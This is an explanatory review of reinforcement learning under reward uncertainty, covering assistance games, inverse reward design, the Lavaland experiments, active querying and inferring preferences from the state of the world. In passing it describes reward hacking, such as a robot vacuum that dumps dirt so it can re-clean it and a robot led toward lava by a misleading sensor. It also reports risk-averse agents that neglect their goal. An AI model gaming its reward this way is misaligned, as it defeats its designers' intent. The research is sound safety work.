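# Uncertain Rewards in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Methods, Test Environments and Results

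## How an agent can be uncertain about its own reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a designer writes a function in advance that scores what the agent does, and trains the agent as if that function were complete and correct. Research on reward uncertainty drops this assumption. The agent still maximizes reward, but the reward depends on what a person wants, which the agent does not know at first and has to infer from the person's behaviour, instructions and corrections.

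Researchers make agents uncertain about their reward because written rewards go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast TalkRL that a reward function specifies the right behaviour for every situation that could arise, and no designer has considered them all. One response, inverse reward design, keeps the written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer meant. A more general response makes the person part of the problem that the agent has to solve.

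An agent's *policy* is a function from what it has observed to a probability for each available action. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common way to train it. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates whether each action led to more or less return than usual, and makes the better actions more likely, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. A *recurrent policy* also has memory. At every step the network passes a vector forward to itself, so an observation from ten steps ago can still affect the next action. Memory is important here because the agent receives evidence about what a person wants piece by piece.

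### Watching an expert who acts alone

The older way to infer a reward function from human behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for the reward that the behaviour maximizes. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so an IRL method also needs either a rule for choosing among them or a probability distribution over them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the plan of running IRL on people and giving the resulting reward to a robot. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward inferred from people's morning behaviour would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize reward for the person. The second, more fundamental flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task as well as possible, as if no robot were there. Someone who quickly makes one cup of coffee does the task well but teaches the robot little. A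 person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate, and the robot might ask about a button it had not seen before. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this teaching and questioning because it is an inefficient way to make coffee.

### The assistance game

The *assistance game* allows an agent to be uncertain about its own reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is.

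Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had earlier defined hidden-goal problems in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). In these problems, an assistant observes the world and all of the user's actions but not the user's goal, which might be a dish to cook or a folder to open. They treated the user's behaviour as a fixed rule in the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the user a player who chooses how to behave, which gives the user a reason to teach the assistant.

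Formally, an assistance game consists of

- a set of world states s, which both players observe;
- a set of actions h for the human and another set of actions a for the assistant;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, h, a) for the next state;
- a set Θ of possible *reward parameters* θ, which fix what the human wants;
- a shared reward function R(s, h, a; θ);
- a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ.

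Play begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. The human observes θ and the assistant does not, though the assistant does have the prior. At each step both players observe the state, both act, each observes what the other did, and both receive R. A solution is a pair of policies, πᴴ for the human and πᴬ for the assistant, and its quality is the expected joint return

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ],

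where the average runs over the prior, the transitions and any randomness in the two policies. The formula contains no term for teaching or for learning. If they occur, it is because they raise the return.

Suppose now that the human follows a fixed policy πᴴ(h | s, θ), perhaps because a program, a *human model*, stands in for her. The game then collapses into a problem for one agent. Take the pair (s, θ) as the full state. The assistant observes s but not θ, and θ never changes during play. When the assistant takes action a, the human's fixed policy supplies h and the world supplies the next state:

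P(s′, θ′, h | s, θ, a) = πᴴ(h | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, h, a) · 1[θ′ = θ].

The last factor equals 1 if θ stays the same and 0 otherwise. The human is now a source of randomness in the environment rather than a decision maker, and the distribution of her actions depends on θ. The assistant observes the new state and h, and its reward is the game's reward averaged over the human's action. Together, these define a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem over time in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. The assistant's best policy in this POMDP is its *best response* to πᴴ.

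To act well, the assistant needs a *belief* b(θ), a probability distribution over the reward parameters. Bayes' rule gives the update after it observes h in state s:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(h | s, θ).

The transition probabilities cancel because they do not depend on θ. The assistant therefore learns about the human's wishes only through πᴴ, and a wrong human model directly distorts its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that even in the full game, where the human chooses her own policy, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief.

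### A worked belief update

The most common human model is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes a person's probability of choosing an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

πᴴ(h | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, h; θ)).

Q is the return the person can expect after taking h, and β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows her chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

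Take a setting from *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), in which an assistant must infer whether its partner wants lemons or plums, and put some illustrative numbers on it. Each goal has prior probability 0.5. Measured against standing still, a step toward the lemons is worth +1 if lemons are the goal and −1 if plums are. A step toward the plums is worth −1 and +1. The person must take one step or the other, and β = 1. Then

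P(lemon step | lemons) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88,

P(lemon step | plums) = e⁻¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.12.

The person steps toward the lemons, and the belief in lemons becomes

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.88.

If she takes a second such step, with the same values, the posterior from the first step serves as the new prior:

(0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) ≈ 0.98.

Each lemon step multiplies the odds on lemons by e^(2β), about 7.4 here, and each plum step divides them by the same number. With β = 0.5, the same two steps would raise the belief only to 0.73 and then to 0.88.

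Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the person behaves as if β = 0.5, so she steps the wrong way 27 percent of the time, but the assistant's human model has β = 3. After a single step, the assistant will be more than 99 percent certain which fruit she wants, and it will be wrong 27 percent of the time.

### One policy or two stages

The obvious way to use such inferences is to learn the reward first and then optimize it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues argued for a single policy that does both at once. It chooses its questions and physical actions together to maximize expected return under an unknown θ. Learning about θ is then worthwhile when it improves later actions enough to offset any return lost while learning.

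Shah illustrated the difference on TalkRL with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. A two-stage system has to settle the reward before it acts, and its guess will probably be wrong. A single policy can make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, then ask Alice about the filling when she comes home and finish the pie. A two-stage system cannot express this plan, because the plan depends on an answer that the robot gets only after it has started acting.

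A second claimed advantage is that the agent chooses questions by how much the answers would affect its future actions. Shah imagined a household robot that instead tries to learn θ in full. It first asks when its owner wants dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, and eventually where she would like to hide if Martians landed. All of these questions bear on her preferences, but an agent that considered the effect on its actions would not ask the last one until there was some sign of Martians.

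The fruit example shows the same effect in numbers. Suppose the assistant makes one irrevocable pick, worth +1 for the right fruit and −1 for the wrong one. After one lemon step, picking lemons has an expected value of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Waiting for exactly one more step doesn't raise this value. If that step also points to lemons, the assistant picks lemons, and if it points to plums, the belief returns to 0.5 and lemons are still as good a pick as plums. Waiting for two more steps raises the expected value to 0.92, because two plum steps in a row would reverse the choice. A learner that aimed only to reduce its uncertainty would give up some reward for the single extra step, while a learner maximizing reward would do so only if it could go on to observe the next step too.

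The third advantage is that the agent can learn from what people do in the middle of a task. A robot clearing dishes may notice someone gathering ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl. A two-stage learner would first have to watch someone make a whole pie, so it could only help the next time.

Shah and colleagues also show formally that an assistance problem is equivalent to reward learning if it has one phase for communication only and a later phase for action only. Reward learning is thus a special case of assistance, and an optimal assistant that can mix the phases does at least as well as one that must keep them separate.

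This result and the rest of the argument are about optimal agents. Shah said on the podcast that the paper writes down the mathematics and examines agents that are optimal for it, without addressing how anyone would build one. He also distinguished what a system does from how engineers train it, since the usual methods of learning from human feedback could in principle produce either kind of agent. Building an agent that handles reward uncertainty is difficult in practice. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes such an agent as balancing earning reward, learning about the reward, and keeping its options open in case its current estimate is wrong. The methods then available required a lot of computation and worked only where keeping options open was not a concern, so the paper's experiments examined learning and keeping options open separately.

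Reward learning systems can also ask relevant questions, so this advantage is not exclusive to assistance. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a reward learner that chooses queries that help it find a good policy, whereas earlier methods tried to estimate the reward equally well everywhere. This largely avoids irrelevant questions. However, a strict two-stage system, which finishes learning the reward before it acts, still cannot start on work that doesn't depend on the answers, such as making a pie crust before asking about the filling.

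### When the human teaches

A human who chooses her own policy will often do better by not behaving like an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the assistant would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02, rather than one of each item, for a reward of 1. But an assistant that expects expert behaviour infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she signals that she is nearly indifferent, and the assistant makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1.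 The two choices give equal total reward when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which is at θ = 41/92, and by symmetry there is another break-even point at θ = 51/92. Between these values the optimal human makes one of each, whereas an expert who ignored the assistant would do so only at exactly θ = 0.5. A person who knows that the assistant is running IRL therefore has a reason to stop behaving as IRL assumes.

The paper then tested teaching on a grid, with both players simulated. The human steered the robot for the first half of each episode while the assistant observed, and the assistant took over from a random position for the second half. The reward was a sum of 3 or 10 features of the map, with weights θ. Two kinds of simulated human were compared. One maximized reward by going straight to the best spot and staying there. The other, the teaching demonstrator, gave up some reward to trace a path whose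 features resembled what the assistant would expect from the true θ, and so visited every area of high reward. Over 500 random draws of θ, the teaching demonstrator did better on all the measures, including how much reward the assistant lost by inferring θ imperfectly.

A follow-up experiment varied how rational the assistant expected the human to be, a setting that plays the same role as β. Losses were smallest at intermediate values. Near zero, the assistant learns nothing from the human's path. At very high values, many θ predict the same best path, so the human cannot show the assistant which θ is hers. The demonstrator in these experiments was programmed with the assistant's learning rule, which an ordinary user would not have.

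### Why exact solvers stalled

The simple reduction to a POMDP also fails when the human is teaching, because her behaviour then depends on how the assistant will respond to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recover a POMDP by imagining a coordinator who plans for both players. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a *decision rule* for the human, which specifies what she would do for every possible θ. The number of hidden states stays small, with one for each combination of world state and θ, but the number of choices grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. With |H| human actions, |A| assistant actions and |Θ| possible goals, the coordinator has |H|^|Θ| · |A| options at every step.

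*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows how quickly this becomes unmanageable. In its cooking game, θ is the recipe the human wants. In each round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, so the coordinator has 27 options per step with two recipes and 243 with four, and would have 177,147 with ten. The problem is worse for an exact solver, because a complete plan must specify how to continue after everything the human might do, at every step until the end.

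Their remedy takes the decision rules out of the search. The human knows θ. At any point in the planning, the solver already has the assistant's intended continuation v(h) for each human action h, so it can calculate directly what a human with a given θ would do. If a plan σ begins with assistant action a, its value is

V(σ; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · maxₕ Σ T(s′ | s, h, a) · V(v(h); s′, θ),

with the sum over next states s′. This is a modified Bellman update, the step that computes the value of a state from the values of its successors. The human's best reply sits inside the formula, and the solver searches over the assistant's three actions alone. Malik and colleagues prove that the optimal solution survives the change and that the cost of each step falls by a factor of |H|^|Θ|. The maximum can also give way to an average over the human's possible actions, weighted by Boltzmann probabilities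 or any other model that depends on their values, so the human no longer has to be perfect.

Their running times with two ingredients were as follows.

| Possible recipes | Standard exact solver | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three ingredients, the standard solver failed to finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The same idea improved approximate solvers. With four recipes and four ingredients, a tree-search method given 30,000 samples reached an average value of 0.63 with the modification and 0.43 without it, though with a wide spread. One of the solved games had about 10¹⁰ states. These problems still include very few of the things a person might want, and the researchers say the problems remain far from the high-dimensional,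 continuous real world.

The larger solutions did show the human teaching the assistant. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich, made from bread and meat, or a soup that also needs tomatoes. The assistant begins with meat. An optimal human then makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. Although waiting makes no progress on the dish, the assistant infers from it that she wants the sandwich, since she would have made tomatoes for soup. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, human-assistant pairs like this always produced the right dish, while pairs built on IRL failed up to half the time.

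It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the assistant. Malik and colleagues paired several kinds of simulated human with assistants trained to expect each kind, in a small kitchen task with four recipes. When the human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, even if she made Boltzmann-style errors. When she did not teach, success fell to about 70 percent, and to about 40 percent if she also made errors. But averaged over all these humans, an assistant trained to expect a rational teacher succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for one trained to expect a rational non-teacher. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from the human's teaching.

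The paper's evidence on whether real people keep up that half is a pilot study with 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each cooked with two virtual robots, one built on the assistance game and one on IRL. Over all the tasks, the difference in success was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The assistance-game robot had a significant advantage only with five recipes, the hardest case. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer". Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both.

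An optimal pair of policies requires a human who is willing to teach and who has agreed on signals with the assistant beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human's policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the two players meet repeatedly and have to learn their policies as they play. It measures *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the pair accumulates and what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such repeated games.

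## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

In an assistance game, the person can act in whatever way helps the assistant learn. Most designers only write a reward function, watch what the agent does, and adjust the function until the behaviour looks right. *Inverse reward design* (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), treats the finished function as another human action to learn from. The function is called a *proxy reward* because it may differ from what the designer wants.

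"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for arriving quickly and penalizes it for crossing grass. She never thinks of lava, and none of her test maps contains any. A robot that takes her reward literally gives lava whatever value the formula produces, and may drive through it. But the missing penalty is poor evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava. Adding a lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour in any test she ran, so she had no reason to include one.

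Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that demonstrations often rely on something like a proxy reward themselves, so demonstrating what she wants may not be simpler for Alice than writing a reward that the robot will second-guess. Nobody can steer a seven-jointed robot arm by controlling its motors directly, so people demonstrate a movement as a series of points for the arm to pass through, and a controller computes the motion between them. Someone who writes a reward likewise leaves the motor control to a planner and only has to choose among the behaviours the planner can produce.

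### From a proxy to a belief

IRD assumes that the designer tends to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour, by her own true standards, in the training environment. To state this precisely, describe each path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as its number of steps and of grass cells, and let the reward be the weighted sum θ · φ(ξ). The true weights θ are hidden, and the designer writes proxy weights θ̃. In the training environment M, she expects the robot to take paths with probability proportional to exp(θ̃ · φ(ξ)), so it mostly takes paths that the proxy scores highly. Let μ(θ̃) be the average features of those paths. The true value of writing θ̃ is then θ · μ(θ̃), and the likelihood is

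P(θ̃ | θ, M) = exp(β θ · μ(θ̃)) / Z(θ).

This is Boltzmann rationality again. The action is now the choice of a reward function, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing one. Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief once it has the proxy:

P(θ | θ̃, M) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β θ · μ(θ̃)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ · μ(θ′)) dθ′.

The integral Z runs over every proxy θ′ the designer could have written. Without it, the belief would give more weight to rewards that value all behaviour highly. Suppose the designer can choose between only two proxies, each producing a different behaviour, and she picks the first. One candidate θ values the two behaviours at 1 and 0, and another values them at 11 and 10. The difference is 1 in both cases, yet with β = 1 the exponential alone would give the second candidate e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much weight. After division by Z, both candidates give the designer's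 choice the same probability, 0.73.

No training path crosses lava, so the lava entry of μ is zero for every possible proxy, and the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. IRD keeps the robot from making the literal robot's mistake of inferring that lava is fine, but it doesn't lead the robot to infer that lava is dangerous. Any caution has to come from the prior and from the way the robot plans.

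Z is the difficult part to compute because the integral covers infinitely many proxies, and evaluating the integrand at just one of them means solving a planning problem to find μ(θ′). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite set of proxies, plans once for each, and replaces the integral with a sum over the stored results. They found that adding a term for the behaviour that is best under the candidate θ itself helped, though it requires solving one extra planning problem for each candidate. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this works because the largest term in a sum of exponentials reasonably approximates the whole sum.

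The second approximation integrates over paths instead of proxies:

Z(θ) ≈ ( ∫ exp(θ · φ(ξ)) dξ )^β.

This turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, then infers a reward as if it had observed β demonstrations with the resulting average features. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The baseline robot planned with the proxy as written. Each IRD robot used one of two approximations of Z, then planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from its belief. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava.

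In the simplest version, the robot observes the terrain directly, with a separate indicator for each type, including lava. A second version models *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree in training, but on the test maps one registers lava as a target and the other registers it as grass. Because the two target indicators match in training, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights, so a proxy that relies on one sensor is no better supported than one that splits the weight across both. A literal robot may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target, whereas a cautious one picks a target on which both sensors agree.

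The other two versions remove the indicators. Each terrain type instead produces a vector of 50 numbers drawn from its own Gaussian distribution, and the designer has no feature for lava. She values the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version she fits a linear function from the raw numbers to these values, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other she trains a classifier to recognize those terrains and assigns the values to its outputs. Neither method is trained on lava, so both give it an arbitrary value.

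With direct indicators, the IRD robot reliably avoided lava, and it was misled by the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot. Results with raw observations were about as good. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. IRD did worse because the classifier is a nonlinear function of the observations, so IRD had to infer both which weights explained the behaviour and where those weights were unreliable. The paper plots the lava rates without printing percentages, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the exact size of the gain.

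The researchers drew the proxy reward at random in the two indicator versions and chose it themselves in the other two, so no real designer took part. The experiments show what follows if designers behave as IRD assumes, but they don't test that assumption.

### Expected reward and the worst case

Uncertainty about lava doesn't by itself keep a robot out of it. Suppose that crossing a patch of lava saves four steps costing 1 each. The robot believes that lava costs 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise costs nothing. These probabilities concern what Alice wants, and the physical result of crossing is the same in both cases. If going round counts as zero, the options are:

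| | Lava costs nothing (0.8) | Lava costs 10 (0.2) | Expected reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | +4 | −6 | +2 | −6 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava, and would do so unless the probability of the bad case exceeded 0.4. The spread of its belief doesn't matter, because maximizing expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which here give lava a penalty of 2. A worst-case agent goes round the lava however unlikely the bad case is, as long as it considers that case at all.

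In practice the agent considers only a sample of rewards from its belief. With five samples it would miss the harmful case about a third of the time, and with 20 about 1 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell relates this to value-at-risk, which uses a low percentile of the possible outcomes instead of the worst one.

Worst-case planning also departs from the assistance game, in which the assistant maximizes expected reward and is careful only when caution increases it. If the robot could ask Alice about lava before choosing, it would cross in the 80 percent of cases where lava is harmless and go around in the rest, for an expected reward of 3.2. Asking would therefore be worth up to 1.2 even to a risk-neutral agent. The robot in Lavaland had nobody to ask, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the belief well.

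### Why risk-averse planning is fragile

Rewards have no natural zero, but a worst-case planner's choice can depend on where the zero is set. In the table, going round counts as zero. If crossing counts as zero instead, going round is worth −4 if lava is harmless and +6 if it carries a penalty of 10. The worst case for going round is then −4, which is below the guaranteed zero for crossing, so the agent drives into the lava even though its belief hasn't changed. An agent maximizing expected reward would make the same choice under either convention.

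The researchers compared three reference points for the reward before running the main experiment. Setting the reward of the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Setting the reward of the average training features to zero makes it fall back on behaviour similar to what it learned in training. The third option adjusts each candidate reward for how much reward it makes available across all paths. The training average worked best. The researchers attributed this to the test maps resembling the training maps, which meant the robot could usually still find a familiar kind of path. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

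A second choice is whether to take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at every step:

whole path: maximize over ξ the value of min_θ θ · φ(ξ);

each step: maximize over ξ the value of Σₜ min_θ θ · φ(sₜ).

The stepwise rule is more pessimistic, since it can evaluate one cell with one reward and the next cell with a reward that contradicts the first. It was still substantially more robust in Lavaland, probably because of sampling. If two unfamiliar terrains are each harmful with probability 0.2, independently of each other, and the belief is represented by 20 samples, the stepwise rule needs one sample in which the first terrain is harmful and one, possibly different, in which the second is. Both are present about 98 percent of the time. To account for both dangers at once, the whole-path rule needs a single sample in which both terrains are harmful, and there is one only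 56 percent of the time.

Neither rule can tell an unfamiliar danger from an unfamiliar benefit. As the researchers point out, a robot that avoids lava because it is new will also avoid a giant pot of gold. The method can also fail to protect against danger if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. For instance, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighting of the three would express what Alice wants, and the worst case over such weightings would offer little protection.

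### A separate reward for each environment

IRD takes a single proxy and asks what else it might have meant. The same likelihood can also make the proxy easier to write. Designers usually tune one reward across several environments at once, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different reward for each environment and combined them:

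P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ P(θ) · Πᵢ P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, Mᵢ).

Each factor is an IRD likelihood for one environment, and the product assumes that the designer's choices are independent given θ. The rewards can be numerically inconsistent because each is evidence only about good behaviour in its own environment.

In this study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid maps, and another 60 did so for a simulated robot arm moving around a person, a vase and a table. They adjusted the weights with sliders, both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Averaged over the grid and robot tasks, separate design took 51.4 percent less time than joint design and received 84.6 percent higher ratings for ease of use. It also reduced *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8 percent in new environments.

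Some of this gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the task. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards, and separate design still had significantly lower regret in both studies. Participants had an easier job than real designers, though, because the experimenters showed them the path to produce. They had to translate a known behaviour into weights but didn't have to decide what behaviour they wanted.

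The advantage of separate design also depended on how well the problem could be divided. In further grid tests, it was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five relevant terrain types. With only two types per map the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five each map was as hard as the joint task, so the two methods performed about equally. Separate design saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, though it still had lower regret and was easier to use. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the inferred rewards, which made the reward more accurate but did not make the robot more careful about lava.

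### Asking the designer to compare rewards

Even a carefully tuned proxy shows only which behaviour is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Once she penalizes stops, her agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight from the training set. Overnight flights never caused a mistake in training, so she doesn't penalize them, and the agent later buys one she doesn't want. IRD can't correct this, because it learns from her proxy only that the $7 flight was the best one available.

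Their method asks Alice to choose between reward functions that the agent has selected. One such query offers two rewards that both ignore stops, where one would buy a $6 flight and the other an $8 flight. She wants neither, but her preference for the $8 flight reveals that avoiding the overnight leg is worth more to her than the difference in price. The agent picks queries by their expected information gain,

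H[answer] − E_θ( H[answer | θ] ),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. The second removes unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew θ, so the agent doesn't ask questions that Alice would answer almost at random.

The tests used a flight-shopping problem with 100 flights and a 10-by-10 grid containing 20 objects to approach or avoid. Full IRD, in which the designer chooses from the whole set of proxies, learned more from the first answer than queries with only a few options did, but after as few as five answers, the smaller queries led to lower regret in new environments. Choosing queries actively instead of at random gave a further large improvement. Another type of query, in which the designer tunes one weight while the others stay fixed, also worked well.

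The same experiments show that an agent can become confident in a wrong reward. When the true reward included interactions between features, the agent could still infer it from questions about simple linear rewards, as long as its candidate rewards included those interactions. An agent that assumed a linear reward also became nearly certain, but performed badly in new environments. The designer in these experiments was simulated, and the inference used the correct value of β for her errors.

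Active queries don't solve the lava problem, because comparing behaviours in a training environment without lava gives no information about lava's weight. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addressed this by continuing to query the designer after deployment, with the agent planning cautiously in the meantime. The agent groups the environments it encounters into batches, asks the designer to answer each query separately for every environment in the batch, and carries the updated belief over to the next batch.

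On a 12-by-12 grid with a simulated designer, this method identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. Active IRD in a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. When each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones, the agent needed about 40 answers. The designer has to judge each environment individually, because one answer per batch did not settle the agent's belief about the reward.

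While the agent was very unsure about the new features, risk-averse planning roughly halved the variance in reward compared with maximizing expected reward. But the risk-averse agent also collected much less reward early on. In the tests without new features, it caught up only when the expected-reward planner had also become optimal, and by then little uncertainty remained. Liampas calls the underlying problem "blindness to success", meaning that the agent values certainty so highly that it may stay in safe cells and ignore its goal. With a large enough penalty on variance, it could even prefer an action that it is sure is harmful.

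The best of the four risk-averse rules in that study subtracted the variance of the reward from its average, with a coefficient of 1. This rule is sensitive to the units of reward. In the lava example, crossing has an expected gain of 2 and a variance of 16, so it scores −14 and the robot goes around. If every reward is divided by ten, the expected gain becomes 0.2 and the variance 0.16, so crossing scores 0.04 and the robot crosses.

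### What people have left in place

Answering questions takes up the designer's time, and some of the answers are already visible in the robot's surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a door without telling it to avoid a vase in the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time without breaking the vase, which she probably would have done if she didn't care about it.

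Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that Alice acted in a Boltzmann-rational way for T steps before the robot arrived. The probability of the state s₀ that the robot finds is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past path | θ),

with the sum over all paths that end in s₀. RLSP adjusts θ to make the observed state as likely as possible. The robot then maximizes the inferred reward plus a multiple of the task reward that Alice specified. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with the task reward alone, with a penalty for any change to the observed features, and with *relative reachability*, which penalizes actions that make other states harder to reach. The table shows which robots behaved as intended.

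| Situation | Task reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to harvest, no task reward | no | no | no | yes |
| Train needs a battery, full task reward | yes | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | yes |
| Train needs a battery, incomplete task reward | no | no | no | yes |
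| Vase far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

In the toy train test, the robot penalized for change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The apple and battery tests show why inferring preferences can do better than a general penalty on side effects. RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. It inferred from a running train and a missing battery that using up batteries was acceptable.

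RLSP failed in the last test for much the same reason that IRD learns nothing about lava. Alice would not have passed the distant vase on any sensible route, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. RLSP succeeded when the robot did not know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes on which she could have broken the vase. The inference also depends on T, the assumed length of Alice's past. If T is too short, the state provides little evidence about what she wants. If T is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, but it infers that Alice is not very interested in apples because she collected only two in 100 steps.

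An inferred reward of this kind also favours leaving things as they are. Shah calls this problem "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. He proposes using the state of the world to form a prior, which the robot then updates as it interacts with the person. This could complement IRD, whose belief about lava is only as good as its prior. But RLSP would not infer that people value things that exist without human action, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere.

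### Moving to neural networks

Almost none of this work used deep reinforcement learning. IRD solved planning problems on a small grid as part of its inference. Ratner and colleagues used a trajectory optimizer and four hand-made distance features for the robot arm. Mindermann and colleagues computed policies by value iteration, which works backwards from the final step to find the value of each state. Liampas used classic Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Shah and colleagues' method needed hand-coded features, a known model of how the world changes, and few enough states to list them all.

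The exception is Deep RLSP, a later version of RLSP for simulated robot control. It uses features from a neural network instead of hand-made ones, and learned inverse models instead of an exact sum over past paths. Starting from the observed state, these models simulate the past backwards by repeatedly predicting the previous action and state that probably led to the current one. The algorithm adjusts the reward so that the agent's behaviour matches the features of these simulated pasts, and trains the policy with deep reinforcement learning. In environments built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, Deep RLSP could reproduce a specific skill from one observed state.

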